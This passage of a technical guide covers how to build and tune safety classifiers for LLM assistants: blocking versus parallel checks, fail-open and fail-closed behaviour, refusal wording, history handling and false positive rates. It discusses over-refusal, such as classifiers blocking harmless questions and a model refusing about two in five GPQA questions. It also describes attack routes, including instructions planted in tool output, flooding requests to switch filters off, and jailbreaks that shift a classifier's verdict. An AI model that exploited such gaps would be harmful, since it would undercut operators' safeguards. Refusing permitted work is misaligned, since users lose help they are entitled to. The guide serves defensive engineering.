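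With a small classifier, a blocking check adds a delay that few people would notice. Running the check in parallel with the model is most tempting when the check is slow, but that is also when the model generates the most text before a flag. Even a check that usually takes 200 ms may occasionally take a full second, and a system that streams without waiting will then release some text before the check finishes.

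The wasted work costs little in ordinary conditions. NVIDIA's example assumes that 2% of requests are unsafe, close to the 189 flags in 10,000 requests in the shop example. If each request contains 2,000 tokens and the model costs $8 per million input tokens, the 189 cancelled calls waste about $3 of input, compared with $157 for the calls that go ahead. In return, 9,811 customers get their answers 200 ms sooner. This seems worth the money for an assistant that only writes text. However, an attacker can raise the cost by flooding the assistant with forbidden requests, since each one starts a paid call that a blocking check would have prevented.

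### Agents that can act

Suppose the shop now gives its assistant a tool that issues refunds, and uses the four-second language model as a concurrent check. The forger submits his fake receipt. After two seconds, the main model calls the refund tool and begins to write a confirmation. At four seconds, the check flags the message and the page replaces the confirmation with "I cannot process this request," but the refund has already gone out. Discarding the model's text doesn't undo a payment, a sent email or a file deletion. Anyone who reads the conversation later will also assume from the stored reply that no refund was issued.

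An agent like this needs a blocking check. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* similarly recommends a blocking check when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and a parallel check when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

Even a blocking check on the user's message covers only the start of an agent's work. The agent then reads search results, files and tool output, any of which may contain planted instructions. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, so an agent that takes over a task gets no input check. In Bedrock, a guardrail set up in the usual way doesn't evaluate tool results or the arguments that the model writes for a tool call, according to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*. The shop's guardrail would check the forger's message but not the amount and account number that the model passes to the refund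 tool.

OpenAI therefore recommends putting a check next to any tool that has side effects. The check runs immediately before each call and can reject that call or stop the whole run. But it covers only tools that the developer has defined as functions, not the toolkit's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files, which can do a lot of damage. For shell commands and other sensitive actions, OpenAI suggests human approval. The run pauses before the action, saves its state, and resumes once a person has decided.

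For both speed and safety, a builder could let the model start reading the request while the check runs but hold every tool call until the check finishes. A fast check will usually finish before the model makes its first tool call, so the wait would be short. The model would still have read the attacker's text, but it couldn't have used a tool to act on it.

### When the classifier is down

As the first section described, PolicyGuard fails closed and Algolia's filter fails open. A classifier can become unavailable without crashing. Algolia lists an expired access key, a misspelt model name and a provider's rate limit among the common causes. The error appears in Algolia's testing area but not in production, so if the shop's key expires, the filter stops working and customers with ordinary questions notice nothing.

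OpenAI's Guardrails library also fails open by default. If a check can't run, the library reports that the check did not trigger and lets the request continue. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe mode", which is nearly the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The setting that stops the request is called "fail-secure mode", so a builder who chooses by name could easily pick the wrong one.

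IORails, one of NeMo's two engines, fails closed. According to NVIDIA's *Generation Options Reference*, when a check breaks down, IORails returns an internal-error message instead of the usual refusal and marks the failure in its log. An operator who can't tell failed checks from refusals will mistake an outage for a wave of harmful requests.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and, as with the shop, one in 100 is harmful and the classifier catches 90% of those. About 20,800 requests arrive during a half-hour outage. If the system fails open, the main model receives about 190 harmful requests that the classifier would have stopped. If it fails closed, about 20,600 harmless requests go unanswered. For a filter meant to block help with weapons, 190 harmful requests may be too many to let through.

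A blocking check also needs a time limit, or a stuck classifier will hold a request indefinitely. Checks that exceed the limit are treated as failed. Suppose 1% of them do. If the system fails open, about 1% of harmful requests go through without a verdict, and perhaps more of the long ones, since longer messages usually take longer to check. If it fails closed, about 1% of harmless requests get no answer, which roughly doubles the number of customers the shop turns away by mistake. A longer limit reduces both problems but lengthens the worst wait, up to ten seconds under PolicyGuard's default. With a limit of 500 ms and a system that fails open, the slowest first word in the earlier example would take 1,300 ms.

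A filter can also fail open or closed under overload, which outsiders can cause. Algolia's filter fails open at a rate limit, so requests go unchecked when traffic is heaviest, and anyone able to send enough traffic could switch the filter off for everybody. Failing closed would protect the model, but the same traffic would then shut out honest customers. Algolia lets customers use the same provider for the classifier and the main model, in which case a busy main model might use up an allowance that the classifier needs. IORails caps the number of requests in progress and rejects new ones when its queue is full, so it fails closed before an excess request has used either model. NeMo's other engine, LLMRails, has no such cap.

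Operators can set different policies for different functions. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI advises failing closed if the review of a proposed action times out. An assistant could follow that rule for its tools and still answer questions in text during an outage. It could also fall back on keyword rules, the simplest of which took about 6 ms in a Red Hat demonstration. But a longer list of patterns in the same demonstration blocked a user who wanted help to "enter recovery mode on my laptop", an ordinary request for an electronics shop.

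### Testing that no model call occurred

The best evidence comes from the main model's side of the system. In a test copy, the builder replaces the main model with a stub, a small program that records every request it receives and returns a canned sentence. Stubs for the tools do the same. The builder then runs five tests:

1. Send a harmless message. The stub should record one call. Without this step, a broken log would look like a successful bypass.
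2. Send a message that the classifier is certain to flag. The records should show no call to the main model, no tokens used by it and no tool activity.
3. Slow the classifier down by five seconds and send the flagged message again. In a blocking system the stub stays idle throughout. In a concurrent system it receives the message at once.
4. Repeat the second and third tests with streaming on, and for every other route to the model, such as retries and handovers between agents.
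5. Switch the classifier off, send both messages, and note whether the system fails open or closed.

The first two tests also catch a check whose condition is reversed. OpenAI's *Guardrails* page has sample code meant to catch requests for help with mathematics homework, but as printed, it triggers when a message is *not* about homework. The sample in *Guardrails and human review* uses the correct condition. A developer who copied the first version would block nearly every customer except those asking for help with mathematics homework.

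Counting all language-model calls can mislead, because the classifier may also be a language model. In a sample log from NVIDIA, one of the five calls is the input check, so the builder should count calls to the main model by name. Red Hat's sample log shows zero calls and zero tokens, but it comes from a service that only checks messages, using a pattern-matching rule and "dummy" in place of a model's name, so it can't show what happens when a real model is connected.

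IORails makes the test easier because it logs the main model's call as a separate entry of type "generation" and returns a log even for a blocked request. A missing "generation" entry is therefore good evidence that no call took place. NeMo's option to run only the input checks skips the main model in LLMRails, but IORails still calls the model and returns an answer. NVIDIA recommends a separate function, check(), which runs the checks without generating a reply in either engine.

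Token counts are weaker evidence when another company runs the model. AWS's sample of a blocked request shows zero input tokens and zero output tokens. The model may never have started, or Bedrock may have discarded its work without charging for it. The request took 721 ms, of which the guardrail used 240. The sample doesn't show whether the remaining 481 ms was ordinary overhead or included time running the model.

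Bedrock's stop reason doesn't show whether the model ran. It is "guardrail_intervened" both when Bedrock blocks a request and when it only masks a name in an answer the model wrote. The detailed trace distinguishes the two cases. It also records how much of the text the guardrail checked, which was 39 of 72 characters in the sample because the developer had marked only part of the message for checking. The trace can contain the unmasked personal details, so operators should keep it out of ordinary logs.

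An operator who uses a hosted service and needs proof that the model did not run on a flagged request can make the check a separate call and have their own code call the model only after the request passes. Their record of outgoing calls then shows whether the model received the request.

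## Writing the fixed reply and handling the next turn

When a check blocks a message before the main model runs, the user sees only the stored reply. The fraud victim whose message scored 0.86 read "I cannot process this request." She had to guess whether the site was broken, the shop didn't deal with fraud, or she had done something wrong. A better reply would tell her that an automatic check stopped the message, what she can do now, and how to report a mistake.

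The shop can write one generic reply for all flags or a separate reply for each category. These hypothetical drafts show both for her message:

| Part of the reply | Generic | Category "forged documents" |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An automatic check stopped this message. The check sometimes makes mistakes. | An automatic check stopped this message because it seems to be about forged receipts. The check sometimes makes mistakes. |
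| What to do next | You can reword your question or contact our staff through the help page. | If someone has used a fake receipt in your name, please call our fraud team on the number below. For a copy of your own receipt, open "My orders". |
| Reporting a mistake | Select "Report a mistake" and we'll look at your message. You don't need to type it again. | The same |

The category reply directs a harmless customer to the right department without any model reading her message, because its author considered which harmless customers might set off the forgery check. A forger gets the same reply, but the fraud team's number doesn't help him.

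If the classifier picks the wrong category, a category reply will confuse the customer more than a generic one would. An attacker can also learn from a named category which check he has triggered. Six categories in ten languages make 60 texts, and someone has to review them all when the policy changes. The shop could write category replies only where harmless users share an obvious next step, and use the generic reply elsewhere.

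A vague reason can be worse than none. Some Claude users see the message "Output blocked by content filtering policy", which sounds like a judgement on what they wrote. Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* explains that the error isn't a judgement about whether the content is appropriate, and that these blocks generally come from efforts to stop Claude reproducing existing material. The message could have included that reason in a few words.

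The report button should attach the request's ID so that staff can find the flagged message. The report must also bypass the classifier, which may otherwise block it too.

### How people react to different wordings

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five kinds of reply. Each of their 480 American participants put eight questions to chatbots and imagined a harmless or harmful motive for each. One question asked for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to offend people. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Participants rated each reply from 1 to 7, and the regression results give these average scores:

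| Reply | Frustration | Helpfulness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2.30 | 5.38 | 5.35 |
| General information without usable details | 3.41 | 3.96 | 4.41 |
| Refusal that offers a related alternative | 4.57 | 2.59 | 3.58 |
| Refusal with a reason | 4.61 | 2.30 | 4.25 |
| Bare refusal | 5.15 | 1.70 | 2.72 |

Giving a reason raised transparency by about a point and a half over a bare refusal, but it reduced frustration by only half a point. People mostly wanted an answer. The most popular kind of refusal gave general information instead, but a fixed-response path can't use it because a model has to write that information for each question. These replies are also somewhat deceptive, since Zheng and colleagues designed them to look cooperative without indicating that anything was left out. Stored text may do worse than the study's refusals, because GPT-4o tailored their reasons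 and alternatives to each question.

Reasons also seem to help less when refusals are frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people answers to 18 general-knowledge questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the answers were refusals, with or without a reason. With two refusals, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. The reasons concerned missing or conflicting information, not safety, so the result may not apply to flagged requests. If it does, a good explanation would help a shop customer wrongly flagged once a year more than a security researcher wrongly flagged several times a day.

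Participants in the same study were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. An operator who judged a check by satisfaction scores alone would probably switch it off.

Language models tend to give a moral reason when they refuse harmful requests. That makes their refusals a poor template for a stored reply, which would accuse every customer whom the classifier flagged by mistake. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 200 harmful prompts and classified their refusals. About 70% gave a moral reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% claimed inability. The study didn't test how users react.

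Interviews support wording that attributes the limitation to the system. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user felt ashamed when a chatbot called her topic inappropriate. She preferred the wording of the companion app Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." The shop's accurate statement that the check can make mistakes serves the same purpose.

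The stored message in Claude Code does the opposite by telling users that their request "appears to violate our Usage Policy". ClawdBytes' *Claude Code's Phantom Policy Blocks Are Frustrating Developers* (2026) describes someone who got this message after asking for the help text of a script that updates Firefox settings. The message does at least suggest pressing escape twice and editing the request.

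The user who liked Replika's wording also preferred an obvious refusal to a gentle change of subject, because she could tell that something she wrote had triggered the system. One interview is weak evidence, but the shop can easily act on it by displaying stored replies in a different style from the assistant's own answers.

A plain tone is the safest choice for a stored reply, because it goes to everyone and a distinctive tone may not suit them all. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) showed refusals in five tones, including humorous, romantic and critical ones, to 22 creative writers. The writers' preferences differed with their beliefs, the stage of the work and the role they gave the AI.

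Some users interviewed by Tang and colleagues found generic crisis referrals dismissive. One worried that calling 988, the American crisis line, could bring the police to her door. A professional suggested offering both 988 and a text line and asking which the person might use, so that they still have a choice. A fixed reply can include both options and that question as easily as a single number.

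### A reply for programs

A shop that builds its assistant on another company's model receives that company's refusals as data and has to turn them into something a customer can read. Anthropic publishes a sample of what its API returns when a classifier declines a request:

| Part of the response | Value in the sample | How the shop's program should use it |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status | 200, meaning success | Don't take it as proof of an answer |
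| Content | Empty | Show the shop's own stored reply |
| Stop reason | "refusal" | Use this to detect the refusal |
| Category | "cyber" | Use it to choose a reply, but expect it to be missing sometimes |
| Explanation | A sentence about cyber harm | Don't build logic on it, since the wording can change |

A program that only prints a refusal's content will show the customer an empty speech bubble. The refusal's category can be any of the four that Fable 5's classifiers detect, or a general one for other harms. It can also stay blank, so a program that identifies refusals by checking for a category will miss some.

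Error monitoring misses fixed replies because they are returned with a success code. Web services use status codes in the 200s for success, the 400s for a problem with the request, and the 500s for a server failure. Monitoring software typically raises an alarm when codes in the 400s and 500s increase. If an update raised the false positive rate from 1% to 10%, thousands of customers could lose their answers while the shop's dashboard showed no errors. Requests sent in bulk have the same problem, because Anthropic marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded".

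Success codes do have the advantage of not triggering the automatic retries that many programs make after a server error. Anthropic warns that the same model will usually refuse again if the request is resent. It advises developers to log every refusal and every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alert on the difference between the two counts, which is roughly the number of requests that got no answer. These logs miss some refusals, because Anthropic returns a 400 code for input that fails its validation checks, and a refusal that the model writes itself arrives as ordinary text.

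Uncounted refusals also distort tests of what models can do. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks*, a refused task typically scores zero by default, just like a failed one. If a model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and solves 60 of the other 80, the test reports 60%, although the model solved 75% of the tasks it tried. Inspect, the institute's software for running such tests, has a setting that turns refusals into visible errors.

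Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text when a refusal cuts off one of Claude's replies. A fragment can mislead. If an answer about replacing a laptop battery stops after "Open the case", the customer may never see the next words, "but unplug the charger first". If a program is reading the reply, the fragment might be half of an instruction to a tool. The fragment may also contain the text the classifier was meant to stop.

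When a fallback model takes over a streamed answer, the application makes an exception and keeps the text already written, because the second model continues from it. The application still has to drop any tool call the first model had begun.

### What to do with the flagged message

A language model retains nothing between calls, so a chat application normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the fraud victim gives up and asks when the shop opens, a classifier that reads the whole conversation will flag that question too, because the sentence about the fake receipt is still in the input.

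Anthropic warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases the flagged turn, or clears the history. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Tim Becker tried to resume several Claude Code sessions on exploit development and got the same error every time. This is consistent with the flagged text still being in the history, but new messages on that subject could also have triggered the check.

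If the classifier reads only the newest message, it lets the question about opening hours through. The application then sends the main model the whole history, including the forger's request from the previous turn, which the model was not supposed to see.

| What the application does | Next harmless message | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the flagged message; the classifier reads everything | Probably flagged again | The conversation is stuck |
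| Keeps it; the classifier reads only the newest message | Passes | The main model reads the flagged text |
| Removes the flagged turn | Passes | The main model doesn't know what the user asked |
| Clears the whole history | Passes | The user has to start again |
| Pins the conversation to another route | Goes to a weaker model or a person | Easy questions get the slower or weaker service too |

Anthropic's sample code clears the whole history, which is simple but would make a customer repeat her order number and everything else she had explained. Removing only the flagged message is usually better for the shop. Her message can stay on her screen, while the copy sent to the model contains a fixed note that a check removed something. Without the note, the model would lack the context to interpret a follow-up about why her question had failed.

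The shop should also count flags outside the conversation. Otherwise, each deletion erases the record of a persistent attacker's attempt. An agent may have read the flagged text in a file or search result, in which case deleting the user's last message would not remove it.

Pinning suits a system with a fallback model. When one of Anthropic's fallback models answers a flagged request, later requests in that conversation go straight to the same model for about an hour, if they have fallback switched on. This avoids paying for an attempt that the first model would probably decline again. To do this, Anthropic stores the model's name and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the conversation so far, but not the messages themselves. Since the hash depends on the earlier messages, deleting the flagged turn should send the conversation back to the first model, though Anthropic doesn't say this explicitly.

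The routing memory isn't guaranteed, so a developer's program must handle the first model trying again at any time. A pinned turn has no refusal marker because no model declined it, so a developer who counts only refusals will underestimate how many answers came from the weaker model.

Giving the fixed reply to every later message in a conversation would be a mistake, because the fraud victim would get the same sentence in response to every question for an hour.

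### How a fixed reply stops being fixed

Some templates repeat the user's message after words such as "Sorry, we can't help with", which lets an attacker write part of the reply. He can screenshot the shop's assistant displaying whatever he typed, and if the web page doesn't treat his words as plain text, they may run as code in the browser. The reply can also put the flagged words back into the conversation history after the application has deleted the original message. It is safer to insert a reference number that the shop's system generates.

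Displaying Anthropic's explanation field causes a milder version of this problem. The text can change without notice, and nobody at the shop has approved it. The shop keeps control if it writes its own reply for each category and uses the generic reply when the category is blank or unfamiliar.

Having a model rephrase the stored text to sound less mechanical reintroduces the risk of model mistakes. If that model sees the user's message, an attacker can also influence it. When Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with messages from a person threatening suicide, Rufus often gave wrong hotline numbers, some with the wrong number of digits. If the operator wants variety, a model can draft ten versions in advance and a person can check them. The program should add any phone number afterwards, from a single stored copy.

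Stored helpline numbers go out of date. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), a study of how language models handle mental health crises, warns that sending someone to a closed or nonexistent helpline can deepen their distress. The company therefore needs to assign someone to call each number regularly. If a line isn't open all night, the reply should give its hours and a second number.

A working phone number can still be wrong for the user's country. Scienceline describes a test of 29 chatbots with messages from a simulated user at risk of suicide. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for a different country. A template with only one number will give the wrong one to every user outside the country it serves.

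A customer's language doesn't reliably show where she lives, since someone who writes in Portuguese may live in Brazil, Portugal or Canada. The shop can choose the number based on her delivery address, or ask where she lives if she has no account. The wording should be in the language of her message. If nobody has checked a translation into that language, the shop can use the language of the website she is on, which she can probably read since she found the chat there.

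## Setting the threshold and estimating the false positive rate

A customer who gets the fixed reply by mistake still has no answer, however well the shop words the reply. The shop can easily underestimate how many customers this happens to, because harmful requests are rare.

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the classifier catches 950 (95%) of the harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only 16% of its flags are correct. At 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless requests, and 66% of its flags are correct.

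The result depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. This table keeps the 95% detection rate and changes the number of harmful requests:

| Harmful requests per million | Flags that are right at a 0.5% false positive rate | Flags that are right at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 66% |
| 100 | 2% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

The odds that a flag is right equal the odds that a request is harmful, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false positive rate. In the first example, that is 1/999 × 0.95/0.005, or about 1 to 5. If harmful requests become ten times rarer, the false positive rate must fall tenfold to keep the same odds. A filter for very rare requests, such as those for help with bioweapons, may belong in the last row, where nearly every flag is wrong even if the classifier is excellent.

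When few replies are harmful, a small rise in the false positive rate can substantially lower the share of flags that are right. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) used two different test programs to run their Russian and English safety classifier on 945 chatbot replies, 6.5% of which were harmful. With the second program, the classifier flagged 15 more harmless replies and one fewer harmful reply. Its false positive rate rose from 2.6% to 4.3%, and the share of its flags that were right fell from 69% to 57%.

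### Deriving the threshold from the costs

A low share of correct flags doesn't by itself mean that the threshold is wrong. That depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let C_fp be the cost of flagging a harmless request, C_miss the cost of passing a harmful one, and *p* the probability that a particular request is harmful. Flagging the request costs (1 − *p*) × C_fp on average, because the flag does damage only if the request is harmless. Passing it costs *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

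(1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss).

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, the system should flag every request whose probability of harm is above 1/101, or about 1%. At that threshold, 100 out of 101 requests are harmless, so an operator who chooses this ratio accepts refusing up to 100 harmless requests to stop one harmful one.

The rule can also be used to work out how a given threshold weighs false positives against misses. If the shop's scores are probabilities, its threshold of 0.80 makes sense only if a false positive is four times as bad as a miss. That may be reasonable for a shop whose main model usually refuses to forge receipts, but the shop should know that it has made this choice. A threshold of 0.5, which Oblakov and colleagues use, implies that the two mistakes are equally bad.

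C_miss is lower than the cost of the harm if the main model often declines the harmful requests that the classifier misses. If it declines nine in ten of them, the cost ratio changes from 1:100 to 1:10, and the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. But the operator has to measure how often the model declines requests that actually get past the classifier, and many of those will be jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's classifiers against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical weapons. Without the classifiers, the model stopped only 14% of the attempts. At that rate, the threshold rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%.

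C_fp is usually lower with model fallback than with a fixed response, so a system with fallback can justify a lower threshold.

Adding human review gives the operator a third choice, known as Chow's reject option. Suppose a review costs a tenth as much as a false positive and the reviewer is always right. With a cost ratio of 1 to 100, review has the lowest expected cost for any request with a probability of harm between 0.1% and 90%. The fraud victim's request, at 0.86, would go to a reviewer. In practice, the shop would have far too few reviewers to cover that whole range.

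### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule needs a probability, but a classifier's score often isn't one. With calibrated scores, about 80% of requests that score 0.80 are harmful. Many classifiers are trained on data in which harmful examples are far more common than in real traffic, so their scores are much too high.

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a training set that is half harmful, but only one request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic. A score of 0.80 means the odds that a request is harmful are 4 to 1 in the training set, but only 4 to 999 in real traffic, a probability of 0.4%. To reach the 1% threshold from the previous example, a request needs a score of about 0.91. An operator who set the threshold at a score of 0.01, believing it meant a 1% probability, would flag far too many requests. The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in training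 as in use, and that harmless ones do too, which is rarely quite true.

The operator can avoid the correction by using a labelled sample of requests. The operator lowers the threshold step by step and counts the extra false positives for each extra harmful request caught. The numbers below are hypothetical and again assume a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Total losses are in units of one false positive.

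| Score threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Extra false flags per extra catch | Total cost if a miss costs 100 | Total cost if a miss costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 850 | 150 | | 15,150 | 1,650 |
| 0.80 | 950 | 500 | 3.5 | 5,500 | 1,000 |
| 0.60 | 975 | 2,000 | 60 | 4,500 | 2,250 |
| 0.40 | 980 | 4,000 | 400 | 6,000 | 4,200 |

If a miss does as much harm as 100 false flags, the operator should lower the threshold to 0.60, where there are 60 false flags per catch, but not to 0.40. If the main model would decline most of the missed requests and a miss does only as much harm as 10 false flags, the operator should stop at 0.80.

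Scores can be calibrated on average and still be badly off for some users. Oblakov and colleagues didn't calibrate their threshold separately for each language. Their classifier flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in ordinary spelling, but 26.2% of those typed with the wrong keyboard layout, which turns Russian words into strings of Latin letters. A customer who forgets to switch her keyboard layout could get the fixed reply to a harmless question about batteries.

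### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on "a set of requests that we know are likely benign" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The harmless requests that the classifiers block make up the safety margin, which Anthropic widened for Fable 5.

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, then under the cost rule the system should flag a request with a 5% chance of being harmful, even though the request is very likely benign. Anthropic gives another reason to flag such requests, which the rule doesn't account for. Many jailbreaks shift the classifier's verdict only slightly, so an attacker who gets past a classifier with a wide margin may reach only requests that were harmless anyway.

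Events soon after the launch suggest how large C_miss can be for an AI company. Amazon researchers found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on June 12, 2026, three days after its release. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. According to Anthropic, weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the direct harm from this miss was small, but the company lost its best product for almost three weeks. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

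A wide margin doesn't justify every false positive. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, reports that shortly after the launch its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched him to a weaker model. Anthropic soon fixed this false positive. The chance that the question is harmful must be far below 1%, so the flag probably came from an error in the classifier's score. A deliberately lowered threshold makes such false positives more common, because a smaller scoring error is enough to push a harmless question over it.

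Anthropic describes the margin as content that is "very likely benign", and in August 2026 it narrowed that margin for biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the change cut biology blocks by about 85%. If people's questions stayed much the same, Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests that the old version blocked.

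In cybersecurity, Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable, but it also began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing these searches may help explain why the cyber check now interrupts Claude Code sessions less often despite the wider margin. Anthropic hasn't published its thresholds or how it weighs false positives against false negatives, so outsiders can't tell whether the margins match that weighting.

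### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's researchers have published two often-quoted rates for their classifiers, 0.38% and 0.05%. The two rates measure different things, so comparing them doesn't establish a nearly eightfold improvement in a year.

| | 0.38% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Date | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
| What it counts | Refusals beyond those the model made without classifiers | All flags, right or wrong |
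| Sample | 5,000 random conversations on Claude.ai | A month of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Subject | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |

Both figures are closer to upper limits on the false positive rate than to the rate itself, because they count all flagged traffic and the researchers didn't sort it into harmful and harmless. The 0.38% is based on only about 19 flagged conversations, so the true flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%.

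Cunningham and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, with their own version of the older design. That version refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system refuses about a third less. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system resisted attacks better.

The policy and the threshold can change the rate far more than that. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic because they had prioritized resisting attacks over almost everything else. An improved version with a policy on the same four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74%. The version that produced the 0.38% figure covered only chemical weapons.

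For that last version, they chose thresholds without estimating how bad each kind of mistake is. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This method is easier than estimating C_miss, but the limit still implies how bad a miss is relative to a false positive, and nobody has examined that ratio.

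An average over all traffic also hides large differences between subjects. These are the results for the same chemical-weapons classifiers:

| Harmless requests | Share that the classifiers flagged |
|---|---|
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (extra refusals) |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from real users | 3.4% (extra refusals) |
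| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test | 26.05% |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the 26% mainly to classifiers that don't understand advanced chemistry well enough. At the same detection rate, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. But larger classifiers haven't solved the problem for people who ask the hardest questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests, Fable 5 scored 93% on the hardest part of GPQA normally and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The drop implies that it refused roughly two questions in five. The two results aren't directly comparable, because GPQA also covers physics and biology and Fable 5's wide margin was deliberate.

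Job length matters too, as Heloir Yan notes in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, using the example of an agent that works for eight hours. If an agent makes 500 requests in a job and each has a 0.05% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9995^500, or 22%. At 0.5% per request, it is 92%. Flags within one job tend to cluster, so the real chances are probably somewhat lower.

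### Ordinary and jailbreak-shaped requests

The measured false positive rate can depend heavily on which harmless requests are used in the test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised safety classifiers and general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. On a set of 300 ordinary harmless requests that excluded borderline cases, the three systems with the best detection flagged between 0.0% and 1.7%, while catching 93–95% of harmful requests.

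Waibl and colleagues also tested harmless requests presented in formats that jailbreaks use, such as encoded text or elaborate role-play. The median false positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard, which had the highest detection rate at 95.3%, flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. The specialised detectors in this test were mostly different products from those in the first, so comparing the medians from the two tests doesn't show how much any one system got worse. Both results are available for one model, Ministral 3B, whose false positive rate rose from 1.7% to 29.3%.

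Few shop customers write in code, but even a small share would matter. If 1% of harmless requests look like jailbreaks, and a detector flags half of those and no other harmless requests, its false positive rate is 0.5%. In the example at the start of this section, only 16% of its flags would be right.

Some of these flags are false positives only under certain policies. Waibl and colleagues label a prompt by its intent, so flagging a harmless question in a cipher would be a false positive. Under the policy Sharma and colleagues used, the same flag would be correct. They trained their classifiers to block attempts to set up coded communication, because a cipher can hide a harmful exchange from the checks.

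*Persona Guardrail*, a paper from Uber, measures how much such a choice can matter. The check blocked 92% of the test messages that combined a valid request with one outside the assistant's job. Its false positive rate was 3.6% when the researchers labelled these messages as ones to block and 17.1% when they labelled them as acceptable, although the check's decisions were the same in both cases.

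### Results on real traffic

False positive rates tend to be higher on real conversations than on tidy examples. *PGuard* (2026), a report by a team at Alibaba, tests several classifiers on two collections of requests that it treats as harmless. Alpaca consists mostly of instructions that a language model wrote, while WildChat comes from real users.

| Classifier | Alpaca requests flagged | WildChat requests flagged |
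|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.62% | 5.47% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.39% | 9.95% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.24% | 10.32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.43% | 13.02% |
| PolyGuard | 0.55% | 14.98% |

In the Alpaca column alone, these five products look equally good and nearly perfect. The WildChat column probably overstates their mistakes, because real users make harmful requests, so some of the flags may be right. The two Qwen3Guard models also ran in a strict mode that counts controversial requests as unsafe.

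For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in most of their experiments so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat. Their classifiers look only for help with weapons, whereas the products in the table cover many kinds of harm. A shop that installs a general safety classifier should therefore expect a rate closer to those in the table than to Anthropic's 0.1%, at least until it adjusts the threshold and turns off categories it doesn't need.

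In *Persona Guardrail*, Uber reports a false positive rate below 1% for a check in production, compared with 3.6% on its own benchmark. The production traffic was easier, probably because the benchmark includes many deliberately difficult cases and most of Uber's customers make ordinary requests. The report doesn't give the number of requests behind the production figure.

### How many tests a claim needs

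A test with no false flags may still be weak evidence that the false positive rate is low. If the rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false flags in *n* harmless requests is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Statisticians usually set the upper bound on *f* at the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/*n*. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

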